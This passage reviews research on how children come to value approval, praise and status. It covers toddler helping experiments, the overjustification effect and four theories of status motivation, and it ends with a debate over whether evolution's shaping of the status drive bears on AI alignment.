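Soft touch is the strongest candidate for an innate social reward. The evidence is strong in monkeys, whose infants preferred a cloth surrogate mother to a wire one that gave milk. Soft touch is also a plausible innate reward in people, because human skin has nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking. Getting a response from something is a weaker candidate, because nobody has shown that babies enjoy it before they have had months of responsive care.

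Babies learn to find their own mother's voice and face rewarding. They differ in whom they prefer because they have heard and seen different people, even if genes supply the tendency to like what is familiar. A warm tone of voice might be rewarding in itself, but the experiments with newborns mostly varied who was speaking, so they don't test this.

It is unclear whether infants find smiles and friendly attention rewarding before learning. Newborns' interest in faces does not show that they do, because babies might also stare at something alarming. The sucking method could provide better evidence if babies in their first hours could use it to choose between a smiling face and a neutral one, or between being looked at and being ignored. A preference that early would be hard to explain as something learned through feeding.

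None of these experiments separates approval from the other rewards that come with it. When an adult smiles at a baby for cooing, the baby sees a bright face, hears a voice, perhaps feels a stroke on the chin, and finds that its noise had an effect. It could enjoy all of these without any idea that the adult thinks well of it.

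## How children take over values from praise, correction and example

A few years after their first smiles, most children follow some standards that go against their immediate interests, such as sharing sweets or owning up to a broken cup. At first adults uphold these standards. A child has internalised a standard when it guides the child's behaviour even if nobody else reacts.

The philosopher Daniel Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, imagines a driver who loves speed and keeps to a 55-mile-an-hour limit only because she might lose her licence. She speeds up where she knows there are no police. A driver who had internalised the limit would keep to it there too. Similarly, if Nina still wanted her classmates' admiration after the sweets and invitations stopped, she might have internalised its value.

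### Three ways to learn a rule

Suppose four-year-old Leo has learned to wash his hands before meals. His mother's reactions may have worked as reinforcement: her smiles made him more likely to wash, and her frowns made him less likely to skip it. He may instead have treated her reactions as evidence of what she wanted to teach him. Or he may have copied his sister or done as he was told, without any reward. These explanations lead to different predictions about what he will do when he is alone in the bathroom.

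| How Leo learned | What he learned | What he should do when nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Washing leads to smiles | Stop, if he has noticed that smiles come only when his mother is there; otherwise carry on until the effect fades |
| Inference | His mother wants him to wash | Still know the rule, but follow it only if he cares what she wants or agrees with her |
| Imitation or instruction | This is what people do before meals | Carry on, and perhaps object when another child doesn't wash |

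Reinforcement could also produce a lasting rule. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, gives the example of a Victorian child who gets attention and smiles for standing up whenever an adult enters the room. The feeling of rising from the chair comes just before the smiles so often that it becomes pleasant in itself. Repetition may also turn standing into a habit that is hard to stop. The pleasant feeling is a learned value, so it should fade if the smiles stop for good, unless the child has also learned to reward itself, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated agent did.

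### Behaviour with and without an audience

Infants of 14 to 18 months will fetch things an adult can't reach, whether or not they are rewarded (*The roots of human altruism* (2008)). According to *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), toddlers help just as readily when no observer is present and when the person they help doesn't thank them. Two-year-olds will solve a problem for an adult who is facing away and hasn't noticed it.

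Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) found that five-year-olds shared more with other children, and stole less from them, when another child was watching than when they were alone. The children evidently knew the rules in both situations, so being watched must have given them an extra reason to follow the rules, most likely a wish to look good.

Having an audience seems to matter less to toddlers than to five-year-olds, which is the opposite of what we would expect if children internalised helpfulness by gradually needing less approval. But the experiments measured different behaviour, and a toddler gives up much less by picking up a clothes peg than a five-year-old does by not stealing. Toddlers may also barely understand that an observer is forming an opinion of them. The results suggest that some helping starts without approval and that concern for reputation comes later, but they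 don't show that any individual child changes in this way.

### Prizes, praise and toddlers' helping

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, tested whether toddlers who already like to help would help more if they got an extra reward. An adult kept dropping things and reaching for them without success. Whenever some toddlers handed something back, the adult said, "For this, you get a cube," and gave them a cube that jingled when they dropped it into a machine. Others got thanks and praise, and the rest got no response.

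Thirty-six toddlers, 12 in each group, helped five times and then took a test with nine more chances to help. During the test, the children got no cubes or praise, and they had to leave an attractive musical toy to help.

| Earlier response | Helped in the later test |
|---|---|
| Cube | 53% of the time |
| Praise | 81% |
| None | 89% |

The result for the cubes is hard to explain with the temporal-difference rule. Suppose helping is worth 1 to a toddler in itself and a cube adds another 1. Under this rule, the value of helping rises from 1 towards 2 while the toddler receives cubes. When the cubes stop, it falls towards 1 but never below it. Toddlers who had received cubes should therefore have helped at least as often as those who had received nothing.

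Psychologists call this kind of result an overjustification effect. One explanation is that people who are rewarded for something they already enjoy come to think they do it for the reward, so they lose interest when the reward stops. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that toddlers may lose interest without reasoning about their own motives, simply because they start to see helping as a means to something better. The toddlers might also have been disappointed, or have understood "For this, you get a cube" as an offer that had ended. Disappointment should wear off, so a second test a few weeks later could help distinguish it from a lasting loss of interest.

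Praise made no reliable difference to how often the toddlers helped, but those who got no response already helped so often that praise could hardly have increased it. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether toddlers find praise rewarding. It does suggest that these toddlers weren't helping for the sake of praise, because most of them kept helping after the praise stopped.

The groups were small, but related experiments point the same way. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) tested whether 96 children would give something up to make an unfair division equal. Those who had earlier received a material reward for sharing equally were less willing to make this sacrifice than those who had received praise or no reward. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), a replication of the helping experiment with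 four-year-olds, found that none of the children who had received rewards stopped helping in the test. That doesn't contradict the original result, since only two of the 12 toddlers in the cube group had stopped altogether.

In the best-known experiment on overjustification, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) chose children of three to five who already liked to draw. Those who drew in order to get a prize were later less interested in drawing than those who had drawn without expecting one. As Lepper and colleagues pointed out, the effect requires some initial interest, because a child who never draws has none to lose. Warneken and Tomasello's results have the same limit, since toddlers who never helped did not reach the test.

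Reviewers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled the experiments in 1999 and concluded that tangible rewards often reduce interest. They argued that people feel controlled by such rewards. Cameron, Banko and Pierce replied in 2001 that the harm occurs mainly when people already enjoy the task, expect the reward, and receive it largely regardless of how well they do. They found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Both reviews are more favourable to praise than to tangible rewards. This may be because people learn from praise that they did well, while a tangible reward gives them a different reason for doing the task.

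### Reward as a message

Adults may use praise to tell children something, and children may understand it that way. A father might want his daughter to put four bricks into a box and praise her for each one. If she only wanted praise, she could keep putting the same brick in and taking it out. If each piece of praise is worth 1, taking a brick out is worth 0 and each step discounts later praise by a factor of 0.9, putting all four bricks away is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.4. Moving one brick in and out forever is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 and so on, or about 5.3, so her father's praise would teach her never to finish.

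A child who treats the praise as a message doesn't have this problem. She can use Bayes' rule:

P(rule | reaction) ∝ P(reaction | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule) is how likely she thought a rule was before her father reacted, and P(reaction | rule) is how likely his reaction would be if that were the rule he had in mind. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose she thinks at first that he is equally likely to want the bricks in the box or on the shelf. She expects praise 90% of the time when she does what he wants and 20% of the time when she doesn't. After he praises her once for putting a brick in the box, the probability that he wants them there rises from 50% to 82%. A second time raises it to 95%. If he then leaves the room, the lack of praise doesn't change her belief, because he couldn't have praised her under either rule. The same lack of praise would lower a value learned by reinforcement.

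In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) studied what adults expect of a learner by checking whether their feedback would let it collect rewards by going round in circles. Thirty-nine adults had to teach cartoon dogs to follow a garden path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. They saw each possible step separately and chose a response on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that a dog could have exploited in this way. Some of the loops crossed the flowerbeds and mixed punishments with rewards. To judge whether a dog would gain from these, Ho and colleagues used each person's own answers about which mixtures a dog would like.

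In later experiments, people trained simulated learners over ten rounds. Learners that treated feedback as a message learned the whole task. Those that tried to maximize reward learned to stay on the path but often didn't enter the house, and their trainers did not correct this by reducing the rewards along the way. The difference also appeared when the learners looked like preschool children.

Not all the adults used rewards to mark correct actions. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 mostly rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which neither account had predicted. When a dog kept performing perfectly in another experiment, people gradually rewarded it less, though they still gave some reward for each correct step. After seven perfect days, the longest loop no longer clearly earned the dog a net reward. Overall, the results are good evidence that adults use rewards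 as messages, at least in a simple game, but only indirect evidence about children, who might not interpret the messages as adults expect.

Adults seem to think about punishment in a similar way. *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that makes the offender worse off. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, had already questioned the common assumption that people learn from others' feedback through the same mechanisms as from other rewards.

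Inference can explain how Leo knows what his mother wants, but not why he cares. He might want to please her, fear her anger or agree that dirty hands are bad. If he wants to please her, her approval must already matter to him, either because of experience or because of something like Byrnes's approval reward. An account based on inference therefore still needs an explanation of why approval is rewarding.

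### Rules from a single example

Children also pick up rules that nobody has tried to teach them. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) showed three-year-olds an adult performing a single action, with no sign in her words or behaviour that it was the right thing to do. When a puppet then did something different, the children objected. In similar experiments that Heyes reviews, three-year-olds said things like "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet acted differently from an adult.

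Nobody had praised the children for the action, so direct reinforcement cannot explain how they learned that particular rule. They may still have learned from earlier praise and correction that adults usually know how to do things. Correcting a puppet is easy, so it doesn't show how strongly the children held the rule or whether they would follow it when they were alone and it was inconvenient.

Children also seem to infer rules from what is common. In an experiment by Roberts and colleagues, children aged four to 13 learned that members of a group listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and some explained that this was not allowed. This tendency would help a child discover what earns respect in a new place, since the child could treat common behavior as a rule.

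### Is there inherited machinery for norms?

Three-year-olds' readiness to see rules everywhere might mean that humans inherit mental mechanisms for learning and following norms. Sripada and Stich (2006) proposed two such mechanisms. One detects the rules of the local community and works out what they require. The other stores those rules and motivates people to follow them and to punish those who break them. On this view, children still have to learn whether their own community forbids cousins to marry or requires hats.

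Heyes argues that the usual evidence for this theory is weaker than it looks.

- **Every society has norms.** People everywhere face similar problems of cooperation, and they might have arrived at norms by using the same general abilities.
- **Norms are important.** So are reading and writing, which are too recent for humans to have evolved machinery for them.
- **Children follow and enforce norms early.** This would be evidence of inheritance only if they had not had enough opportunity to learn. Parents teach infants to share, and they reveal their attitudes in casual remarks, for instance about fairness in a picture book.
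- **People follow norms for their own sake.** The Victorian child who comes to enjoy standing up shows how they might learn to.

She proposes instead that thinking about norms is a "cognitive gadget", a mental skill that children build through contact with other people, much as they learn to read. Young children follow rules through ordinary learning from rewards and examples. They also enforce rules without meaning to, because familiar behaviour makes them feel comfortable and friendly while unfamiliar behaviour makes them uneasy. Later, they learn to think about the rules themselves by hearing people discuss what is allowed or forbidden.

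Heyes cites brain research to support this. When people learn that others agree with their judgement of a face or a piece of music, parts of the brain that respond to food and money become active. Another study found that people learn which option a group prefers through the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms they use to learn which box gives more points. These findings make it likely that ordinary reward learning helps people learn norms, but they don't rule out special machinery for norms, which could identify a rule and then use the common reward system to motivate people to obey it.

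Kelly describes several ways in which a specialised norm system might do this. It could connect rules to basic emotions such as anger and disgust, to a wider range of motives including the urge to imitate, or to more general good and bad feelings. It could also have a motive specific to norms. He doesn't choose between these, but he thinks nobody has yet made a convincing case for a special motive. If the system uses motives from elsewhere, its supporters still need to explain where those motives come from, just as Heyes does.

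The two sides are also closer on social rewards than on norms. Heyes accepts that genes have made humans more attentive to faces and voices, and more sensitive to social rewards, than their ancestors were. A learning theory of status could start from these traits. To test her account of norms, she recommends comparing children who have had different opportunities to learn. If adult conversation builds the ability to think about rules, children who hear more discussion of right and wrong should develop it sooner or in a different form. If the ability appears before children have had enough information to learn it, that would support the view that it is inherited.

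Schmidt and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the dispute. An inherited mechanism that quickly detects rules would produce the result, but three years' experience of adults who usually had a right way of doing things might also produce it, especially since the adult's action was the only example the children had seen.

### Why approval might spread norms

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues philosophically that approval and disapproval helped norms spread from early in human history. The paper counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, so its argument doesn't require language or special mechanisms.

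Two arguments suggest that evolution would tend to favour people who find approval rewarding. The first is that learning from other people's approval and disapproval is safer and faster than learning from the consequences of mistakes. A scolding only upsets a child who is about to eat a poisonous mushroom, but eating it could kill them. A poor harvest comes months after a planting mistake and could also be due to the seed, soil or weather, whereas an experienced farmer can frown while the learner is still planting. The second argument is that approval is valuable because it brings a good reputation. People in mobile foraging bands own little because they have to carry it, so a good reputation may be the most valuable thing they have.

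A learner who responds to approval is easy to exploit, since a rival could praise them for farming badly. The paper argues in response that parents have little reason to mislead their own children. It also draws on Kim Sterelny's account of early human cooperation, which may go back 1.8 million years. In a group hunt, everyone can see who takes too much meat and has a reason to object. Simple sharing norms could have started this way, without institutions to make people trustworthy.

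Both arguments explain why responding to approval would be useful, but not how a child comes to find it rewarding. The paper suggests that children could learn this from experience alone. A happy caregiver tends to bring warmth, food and gentle touch, while an angry one may shout. Babies start learning these connections early, and so come to treat the caregiver's pleasure as good and her anger as bad. Castro and Toro also think that approval spreads norms, but they attribute its power to a special adaptation.

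The theory that children learn to value approval fits Harlow's results better than the feeding theory does, because it includes touch among the innate rewards. It still has to explain how children come to value approval from classmates and strangers as well as caregivers, and why approval still matters to them as adults. It may still matter because its benefits never quite stop, as with the retired surgeon. The paper presents this theory as a possible explanation and doesn't test it against one in which approval is rewarding from birth.

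### How reward learning changes with age

If children learn values partly from approval, how well they learn may depend on their age. Researchers usually study this with games in which people choose between options that give rewards at different rates. They then find the learning rate (α in the earlier rules) that best fits each person's choices.

*Reinforcement learning across development* (Nussenbaum and Hartley, 2019) reviewed ten years of this research. It found that people became better from childhood to adulthood at giving recent results the right amount of weight for the task, but that learning rates did not simply rise or fall with age. People also explored less as they grew older and were more likely to choose the option that seemed best.

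How much weight a learner should give each new result depends on whether the odds in the task change. Suppose a child believes that one box contains a sweet 80% of the time and another 50% of the time. She opens the better box and finds nothing. With a learning rate of 0.5, her estimate drops from 0.8 to 0.4, so she switches to the other box. With a rate of 0.1, it drops only to 0.72 and she stays. If the odds never change, the low rate is better. If someone has stopped filling the first box, the high rate is better, because she switches after one miss, whereas with the low rate she would still prefer that box after three.

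Fitted learning rates can also differ because they measure different things. A child who forgets what happened two turns ago will seem to rely heavily on the latest result, so a model that leaves out forgetting may give her a high learning rate. Researchers also use different versions of the model, so it is risky to compare rates across studies or treat a rate as a fixed trait of a child.

Some kinds of feedback are easier for young children to use. In *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* (Hill, Tripp and colleagues, 2025), children aged three to 17 and adults played a video game in which they learned from rewards where to reach. When the target was a continuous range and good reaches were only sometimes rewarded, children aged three to eight failed to learn. They did much better with separate targets and a consistent reward. Hill and colleagues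 attribute the improvement with age to steadier movements and more exploration after a failure. If approval works in a similar way, occasional praise for something vague like being good may teach a four-year-old little, though learning a social rule is very different from learning where to reach.

Learning from correction may change more with age than learning from praise. Pauli, Brazil and colleagues (2023), in *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence*, found that learning from punishment differed between childhood and adolescence while learning from reward stayed stable.

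Children also get better at judging what a reward means as they grow older. In an experiment by Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020, *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning*), 90 people aged 7 to 25 chose between two options while hidden agents sometimes interfered with the results. The older participants made better use of what they knew about the agents when deciding how much to learn from a result. Children may need the same skill to interpret praise. A grandmother who calls every drawing wonderful tells a child very little about any one of them, and a seven-year-old may be less likely than a teenager to take that into account.

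## Four accounts of how people come to want status

When Tess was five, she drew the crane on the building site opposite her flat. Her father was delighted and stuck the drawing on the fridge. Thirty years later she is an architect and spends many evenings on competition entries. They rarely earn her money, but the architects she admires look at the results, and she wants them to respect her work.

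Some of Tess's effort may have nothing to do with respect. *Be careful what you wish for* notes that a desire for achievement can make people work just as hard as a desire for status. It also argues that people give less status to those they think are seeking it, so Tess has a reason to play down that motive. If she does want respect, four main accounts could explain how she came to want it, and they differ on what her genes contributed.

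### Association

On the first account, genes made only simple things rewarding, such as food, warmth, touch and relief from pain. Suppose an artist's father praised her as a child, and his praise came with hugs and sometimes a biscuit. Praise then acquired some of their value. At school, children who liked her drawings shared things with her and took her side in quarrels. At work, respect brought her commissions and help from colleagues when she fell behind. Once her world model included the idea of being respected, that idea took on the value of everything respect had brought her.

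People probably come to value money because they have used it to get other things they like. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes writes that he likes having money for this reason, and not because of any innate drive. He thinks it is worth considering whether people learn to want status in the same way, though he strongly believes they don't.

One of his reasons is that he would be excited to learn that Taylor Swift knew who he was and thought fondly of him. A reader replied that association can explain that excitement too, because the brain may predict that attention from someone so famous will bring benefits.

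If the association account is right, praise could become unpleasant. Suppose Tess had a brother whose parents praised him for washing up well and then always gave him more washing up to do. By that account, he should learn to dread their praise. If praise is innately pleasant, he should still enjoy it a little, at least until he remembers the extra work.

Tess also has to keep working for a reward that may be ten years away. If she discounts future rewards by 10% a month, respect in ten years is worth about three millionths as much as respect today (0.9^120). At 1% a month, it is worth about 30% as much. So she must either be very patient or get smaller rewards along the way, and a colleague's occasional compliment might be enough.

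The account does not so easily explain why people seek admiration in places where it has never brought them anything else. Someone may spend years building a reputation on an internet forum under a false name. They could have learned to value admiration at school and work and carried that over to the forum, but after years of forum points that bring nothing else, admiration there should gradually lose its value. As with the retired surgeon's reputation, the account works only if some benefit has continued.

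### Control

Cannell's account replaces the list of bodily rewards with empowerment, the general drive for influence. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that this drive explains much of what people value, including knowledge, power, status and fun. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for the love and empathy that bind people to family and allies.

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* defines empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it can later sense. Cannell prefers a version that uses the state of the world:

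E = max I(A; S′)

- A is the sequence of actions the agent might take.
- S′ is the state of the world afterwards.
- I(A; S′) is the mutual information between them, or how many bits the actions tell you about the resulting state.
- "Max" means that we use whatever mix of actions makes this number largest.

He prefers this version because an agent that only wanted to control what it saw could do very well by moving in front of a mirror.

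If every action has a fixed result, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. If Tess, alone in her room, can bring about four outcomes, such as holding one toy or another, her empowerment is 2 bits. If her father will also fetch any of 12 things from a high shelf when she asks, she can bring about 16 outcomes, and her empowerment rises to 4 bits. If he ignores what she asks for, her empowerment stays at 2 bits.

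The innate part is a drive to gain control, together with curiosity, and Tess learns the rest. As a baby she learns to control her arms. She then discovers that her parents' moods and beliefs greatly affect what happens to her, and tries to control those too. Cannell argues that the learning signal is the same whether the hidden fact is about the position of a limb or about somebody's mind. By adulthood, status is a good measure of how much influence she has over other people. She wants respect from leading architects because the people they respect get to decide what is built.

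Simulated agents that seek empowerment learn a lot without other rewards. Cannell cites agents that use keys, escape from predators and learn to run and hop. The babies who babbled so much at the responsive toy car may also have enjoyed control. But neither finding shows that a drive for control grows into a wish for respect.

This account's distinctive prediction is that Tess should not value praise she gets whatever she does. If her grandmother calls every drawing wonderful, Tess has no control over that praise. The formula also treats smiles and frowns alike. A child who can produce either one at will has one bit of control over her father's face, whichever she chooses. Cannell could reply that a pleased father will do more for her afterwards, so making him smile gives her more control in the long run, but she would then have to look further ahead.

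Byrnes doubts that an infant can do this. His example is a set of lock picks, which gives you more options if you get locked out and fewer if the police search you. You can't tell whether carrying them is empowering without some idea of where you will be later. He also points out that newborn bats flap their arms constantly and newborn humans don't, although flapping is equally useless to both at that age. He infers that animals have innate drives to practise particular movements.

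Cannell answers that estimates of control need only use what the baby already knows, and that bats and babies move differently mainly because their arms are built differently. This answer works better for limbs than for reputation, because a baby sees straight away what its arm does, while the benefits of impressing someone may arrive months later and through several other people. Cannell accepts that nobody can calculate empowerment exactly over long periods, so his account depends on the brain having a good approximation. If that approximation included a special response to other people's approval, his account would be much closer to Byrnes's.

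### Approval reward

In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes proposed two innate drives, one to feel liked or admired and one to feel feared. He has since concluded that the wish to be liked or admired comes from a more general approval reward, not a drive of its own. He still treats the wish to be feared as separate, so approval reward is meant to explain prestige but not dominance.

In a comment on *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, he describes the central case. You get a reward when another person, especially a friend or idol, seems to feel good while thinking about you and interacting with you, and the opposite when they seem to feel bad. "Friend or idol" is his shorthand for someone whom the innate circuits described earlier mark as both friendly and important. Tess learns who these people are and what pleases them.

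The reward then spreads in several steps.

1. Tess's father looks at the crane, then at her, and beams. She gets an approval reward.
2. She learns to expect it, so it feels good just to think of showing him her next drawing.
3. As an adult, she imagines an architect she admires looking at her competition entry. This produces a weaker form of the same reward, although the architect hasn't seen it.
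4. A friendly comment online has a similar effect without a face or voice, because it means much the same thing to her.

Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, usually without noticing. When someone important to him compliments a blog post, he feels a strong urge to reread it, and he thinks he does so while imagining that person reading along and liking each paragraph. The number is a guess, and introspection is weak evidence. But imagined approval would explain how Tess keeps going for ten years, since she gets a little of the reward every evening.

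She may think, "He'll like this," and enjoy the thought, while her reputation improves as a by-product, without having prestige as her goal. Byrnes admits that this is hard to distinguish from a theory in which prestige is always the goal, but one of his examples may help. He knows an eight-year-old who begs adults to watch him beat the last enemy in a video game. In Byrnes's made-up version of the conversation, the adult watches, says he doesn't care and walks off, and the boy thanks him joyfully, even though he has gained no standing. Byrnes's explanation is that the boy loves the game and assumes that anyone watching must love it too.

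The theory also predicts that the effect of approval depends heavily on who gives it. A thirteen-year-old will copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds. Tess should care more about one kind word from an architect she idolises than about ten from people she considers unimportant, and she may enjoy annoying a rival.

Byrnes thinks that approval reward also makes people follow the norms of those they admire and punish others for breaking them. A reader pointed out that this doesn't explain how the punishment began. If Tess scolds a liar, she can win approval only if onlookers already take scolding as a sign that she values honesty, so somebody must first have punished liars for another reason. Byrnes suggested that people at first got angry with anyone who made their lives worse, and onlookers learned to treat anger as a sign of what a person cares about. After that, showing anger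 could win approval.

Byrnes thinks a single circuit produces both sympathy and approval reward, and that it responds weakly in people whose bodies react little to others. Some people seem not to fit this theory. One reader reported being very sensitive to other people's opinions but feeling almost no concern when they suffered. Byrnes speculated that she might not be noticing her sympathy, or might have learned to shut it off because it was too painful. Either is possible, but the theory is difficult to test when exceptions can be explained in so many ways.

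The most serious difficulty is that status is relative. Approval reward involves no comparison with other people, so Tess should be content if the architects she admires think equally well of everyone in her office. Yet *Striving for superiority* found that participants felt better when they alone had high status. Byrnes could say that people get less attention when everyone is admired, but he would need to show that this explains the result. He accepts that approval and status don't always go together. He suggests that people might in future become addicted to flattering digital friends, who would give them plenty of approval but no status.

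### A dedicated motive

In the last account, evolution gave humans a motive to seek respect because high standing helped people survive and have children. *Social hierarchies and social networks in humans* also links high standing to better health and well-being. Anderson and colleagues add that a motive for status appears across social species.

The innate part is a desire for respect and deference for their own sake. It would probably come with a tendency to watch one's own rank and react strongly to threats to it. People have to learn what earns respect. According to Anderson and colleagues, a person gains status by seeming good at something that matters to others and willing to use that ability for their benefit. Tess had to learn that drawing earned her respect at home, and that her colleagues care more about whether she can solve their problems with a difficult site.

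To count as fundamental in their review, a motive must be universal and not derived from another motive. Satisfying it must also affect long-term well-being and health, and people must pursue it in many kinds of situation. The review also notes that people sometimes protect their status in ways that may make others like them less, such as boasting about their abilities or refusing to ask for help. Someone who only wanted to be liked would have little reason to do either.

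This account predicts that Tess will care about her rank. If she were offered two jobs with the same pay and work, she should prefer the small practice where she would be the most respected person to the famous one where everybody would be her equal. Approval reward might instead draw her to the famous practice if her idols worked there.

The main objection to this account is that it gives no mechanism. If Turner is right, genes can't just attach a reward to the learned idea of rank, and Anderson and colleagues don't propose another way for genes to make rank rewarding. They don't need to, because they are asking whether the motive exists, and "fundamental" in their sense doesn't imply "innate". In *Social status part 2/2*, Byrnes makes a related complaint about theories that explain a human behaviour, such as leading or imitating successful people, by positing an innate drive to do it. He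 thinks such drives are at "the wrong level" for genes to build into a brain.

The evolutionary benefits of high status don't show which of the four accounts is right either, because we would expect those benefits on any of them. Byrnes notes that people avoid cliffs both because they know a fall would hurt and because they have an innate fear of heights. They avoid playing with loaded guns only because they have learned to, and avoid large harmless spiders because of an innate fear. Avoiding cliffs and avoiding loaded guns both help people survive, so we can't tell from a behaviour's usefulness alone whether it is innate.

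### Cases that would separate them

All four accounts can explain the drawing on the fridge and the evenings of work. They differ about less usual situations.

| Situation | Association | Control | Approval reward | Dedicated motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues still admire Tess and follow her advice, but this no longer brings her money, help or safety | Her interest fades | It lasts | It lasts | It lasts |
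| People she likes praise her sincerely whatever she does | Pleasant if such praise has led to other rewards | Worth little | Pleasant | Pleasant |
| People she likes do what she wants but think badly of her | Fine if the rewards keep coming | Fine | Unpleasant | Disappointing |
| Everyone in the office is equally admired | Fine if she gets the same benefits | Fine if she has the same influence | Fine | Disappointing |

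These predictions assume that each account works alone. They also describe how Tess should feel once she has had time to learn, because an old habit could produce almost any of these results in the first few weeks.

### Tyre's argument from evolution

People who worry about advanced AI often use human evolution as a warning. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, success at passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives carry. Yet people who could have many children use condoms. If selection for one result produced creatures that want something else, training an AI for one result might also produce an AI that wants something else.

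Tyre argued in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that evolution aligned people with status better than with reproduction. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing, whereas the status drive still seems to lead people to seek status in modern life. The marks of status vary enormously between cultures, but people learn to recognise them. They also plan for decades to gain status, in careers that did not exist when the motive evolved.

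Tyre later called the essay badly written and made a narrower claim. He had once accepted that evolution could never have made people want genetic fitness, because our ancestors had no such concept. On that view, evolution can only give animals desires for things close to the senses, such as sweetness, and those desires lead them astray when conditions change. Tyre thinks status is a counterexample. He compares the desire for status with heterosexual men's attraction to features such as unwrinkled skin, which were once signs of fertility. A man who learns that a woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive, so he seems to want the features themselves. Tyre can't list similar features for status. If people only wanted certain looks or gestures from others, they wouldn't care about their reputation on forums where nobody sees anyone's face.

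This matters for AI alignment because developers want an AI to pursue an abstract goal in situations unlike those it was trained on. If evolution managed something similar, that weakens one argument that it can't be done. Tyre does not conclude that alignment is easy, or that evolution succeeded in aligning humans to genetic fitness.

How far the example supports him depends on which account of status is right. It supports him best if people have a dedicated motive for status. If people learn to want status by association, evolution supplied only simple rewards, and people keep wanting status because it still brings rewards. On Cannell's account, evolution did give people an abstract goal, but that goal was control rather than status. Byrnes's account falls in between. He replied to Tyre that approval reward has to start with the sights and sounds of real people and only later spreads to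 forums. Approval reward relies on the overlap between the ideas "I am happy" and "you are happy". He thinks this mechanism works for some social goals but could not make anyone want genetic fitness, which has no such overlap.

### Replies to Tyre

Tyre himself raised the objection in a footnote that "status" may just be our name for whichever ancient social goals happened to carry over to modern life, which would be like painting a target around an arrow after it has landed. A reader developed this objection, arguing that people form the idea of status by watching what humans pursue, so if our genes had made us pursue something slightly different, we would have called that status instead. Learning that being groomed is a mark of status among some primates did not make this reader want to be groomed.

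This is a good objection to the claim that evolution hit its target precisely. To answer it, someone would have to define status without looking at what people want, perhaps as respect and voluntary deference, and then check whether people pursue exactly that. The objection is less damaging to Tyre's narrower claim, because whatever we call the goal, people still pursue it through careers and websites that evolution could not have prepared them for. The same reader accepted that this was a small piece of evidence against one of the many reasons for pessimism about AI.

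Others replied that evolution never selected for status itself. Status was at most a stand-in for fitness, and probably a poor one today, when a person may put off having children to become a partner in a law firm. They argued that developers who wanted an AI to pursue one goal would not call it a success if it reliably pursued another. Any intelligent system may turn out to have some stable pattern in its goals, but the difficult part is choosing the pattern beforehand. Tyre called this "super relevant" and agreed that such an AI would be a failure, but he was still impressed that evolution had connected people's planning to a learned, abstract idea at all.

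It may also be a mistake to look for a single status motive. One reader distinguished four things that Tyre's essay had treated as one: people can be motivated by their model of the world and not only by their senses, they can plan for years, their motives can all serve one purpose, and that purpose can match something we could specify independently. Tyre's examples support the first two, but these are common, since people also plan for years around having children. The reader thought that the last two were rare, and that most people have a collection of motives loosely related to status.

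Some psychologists measure these motives separately. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* describes a questionnaire by Reiss and Havercamp that covers 16 motives with eight questions each. Power (the desire to influence), status (the desire for social standing) and acceptance (the desire for approval) each have their own scale. They correspond roughly to the control, dedicated-motive and approval accounts. Separate scales do not prove that the brain has separate mechanisms, because one mechanism could produce different answers to different questions. But they do let researchers test whether people who score high on one scale also score high on the others.

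If there are several motives, more than one of the four accounts could be true of Tess. She may have started drawing because it pleased her father, but may now keep working more for the chance to decide what gets built. Evidence for one account would then count against another only where the two make opposite predictions, as they do about praise she gets no matter what she does.

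## What children, adults and monkeys show about status

Recognising rank, preferring people who have it and wanting it oneself are different things. A child can know who is in charge without liking that person, and she can like the most popular girl in her class without wanting to take her place. The four accounts of Tess's ambition differ on where the desire for rank comes from. Most experiments with infants test only whether they recognise rank, which a child could do very well without caring about her own.

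### What infants expect when two rivals meet

Thomsen and colleagues (2011), in *Big and Mighty*, showed infants an animation of a large and a small block, each with an eye and a mouth. At first each block crossed a platform alone, the two going in opposite directions. Then both started across at the same time and bumped into each other three times in the middle. Finally, one bowed down and moved aside to let the other pass. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers timed how long the infants kept looking after the animation froze.

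In the first experiment, 16 infants aged 11 to 16 months looked for an average of 20 seconds when the large block gave way and 12 seconds when the small one did. A second experiment compared age groups of 16 infants each.

| Age | Large block gives way | Small block gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6.0 seconds | 8.2 seconds |
| 9 months | 11.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 months | 21.7 | 14.4 |
| 12 to 13 months | 29.0 | 18.0 |

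Only the oldest group showed a clear difference. The result at ten months was barely significant, and wouldn't have been if the researchers had tested for a difference in either direction rather than just the one they predicted. The ability probably appears around this age, but we can't tell the exact month from these results.

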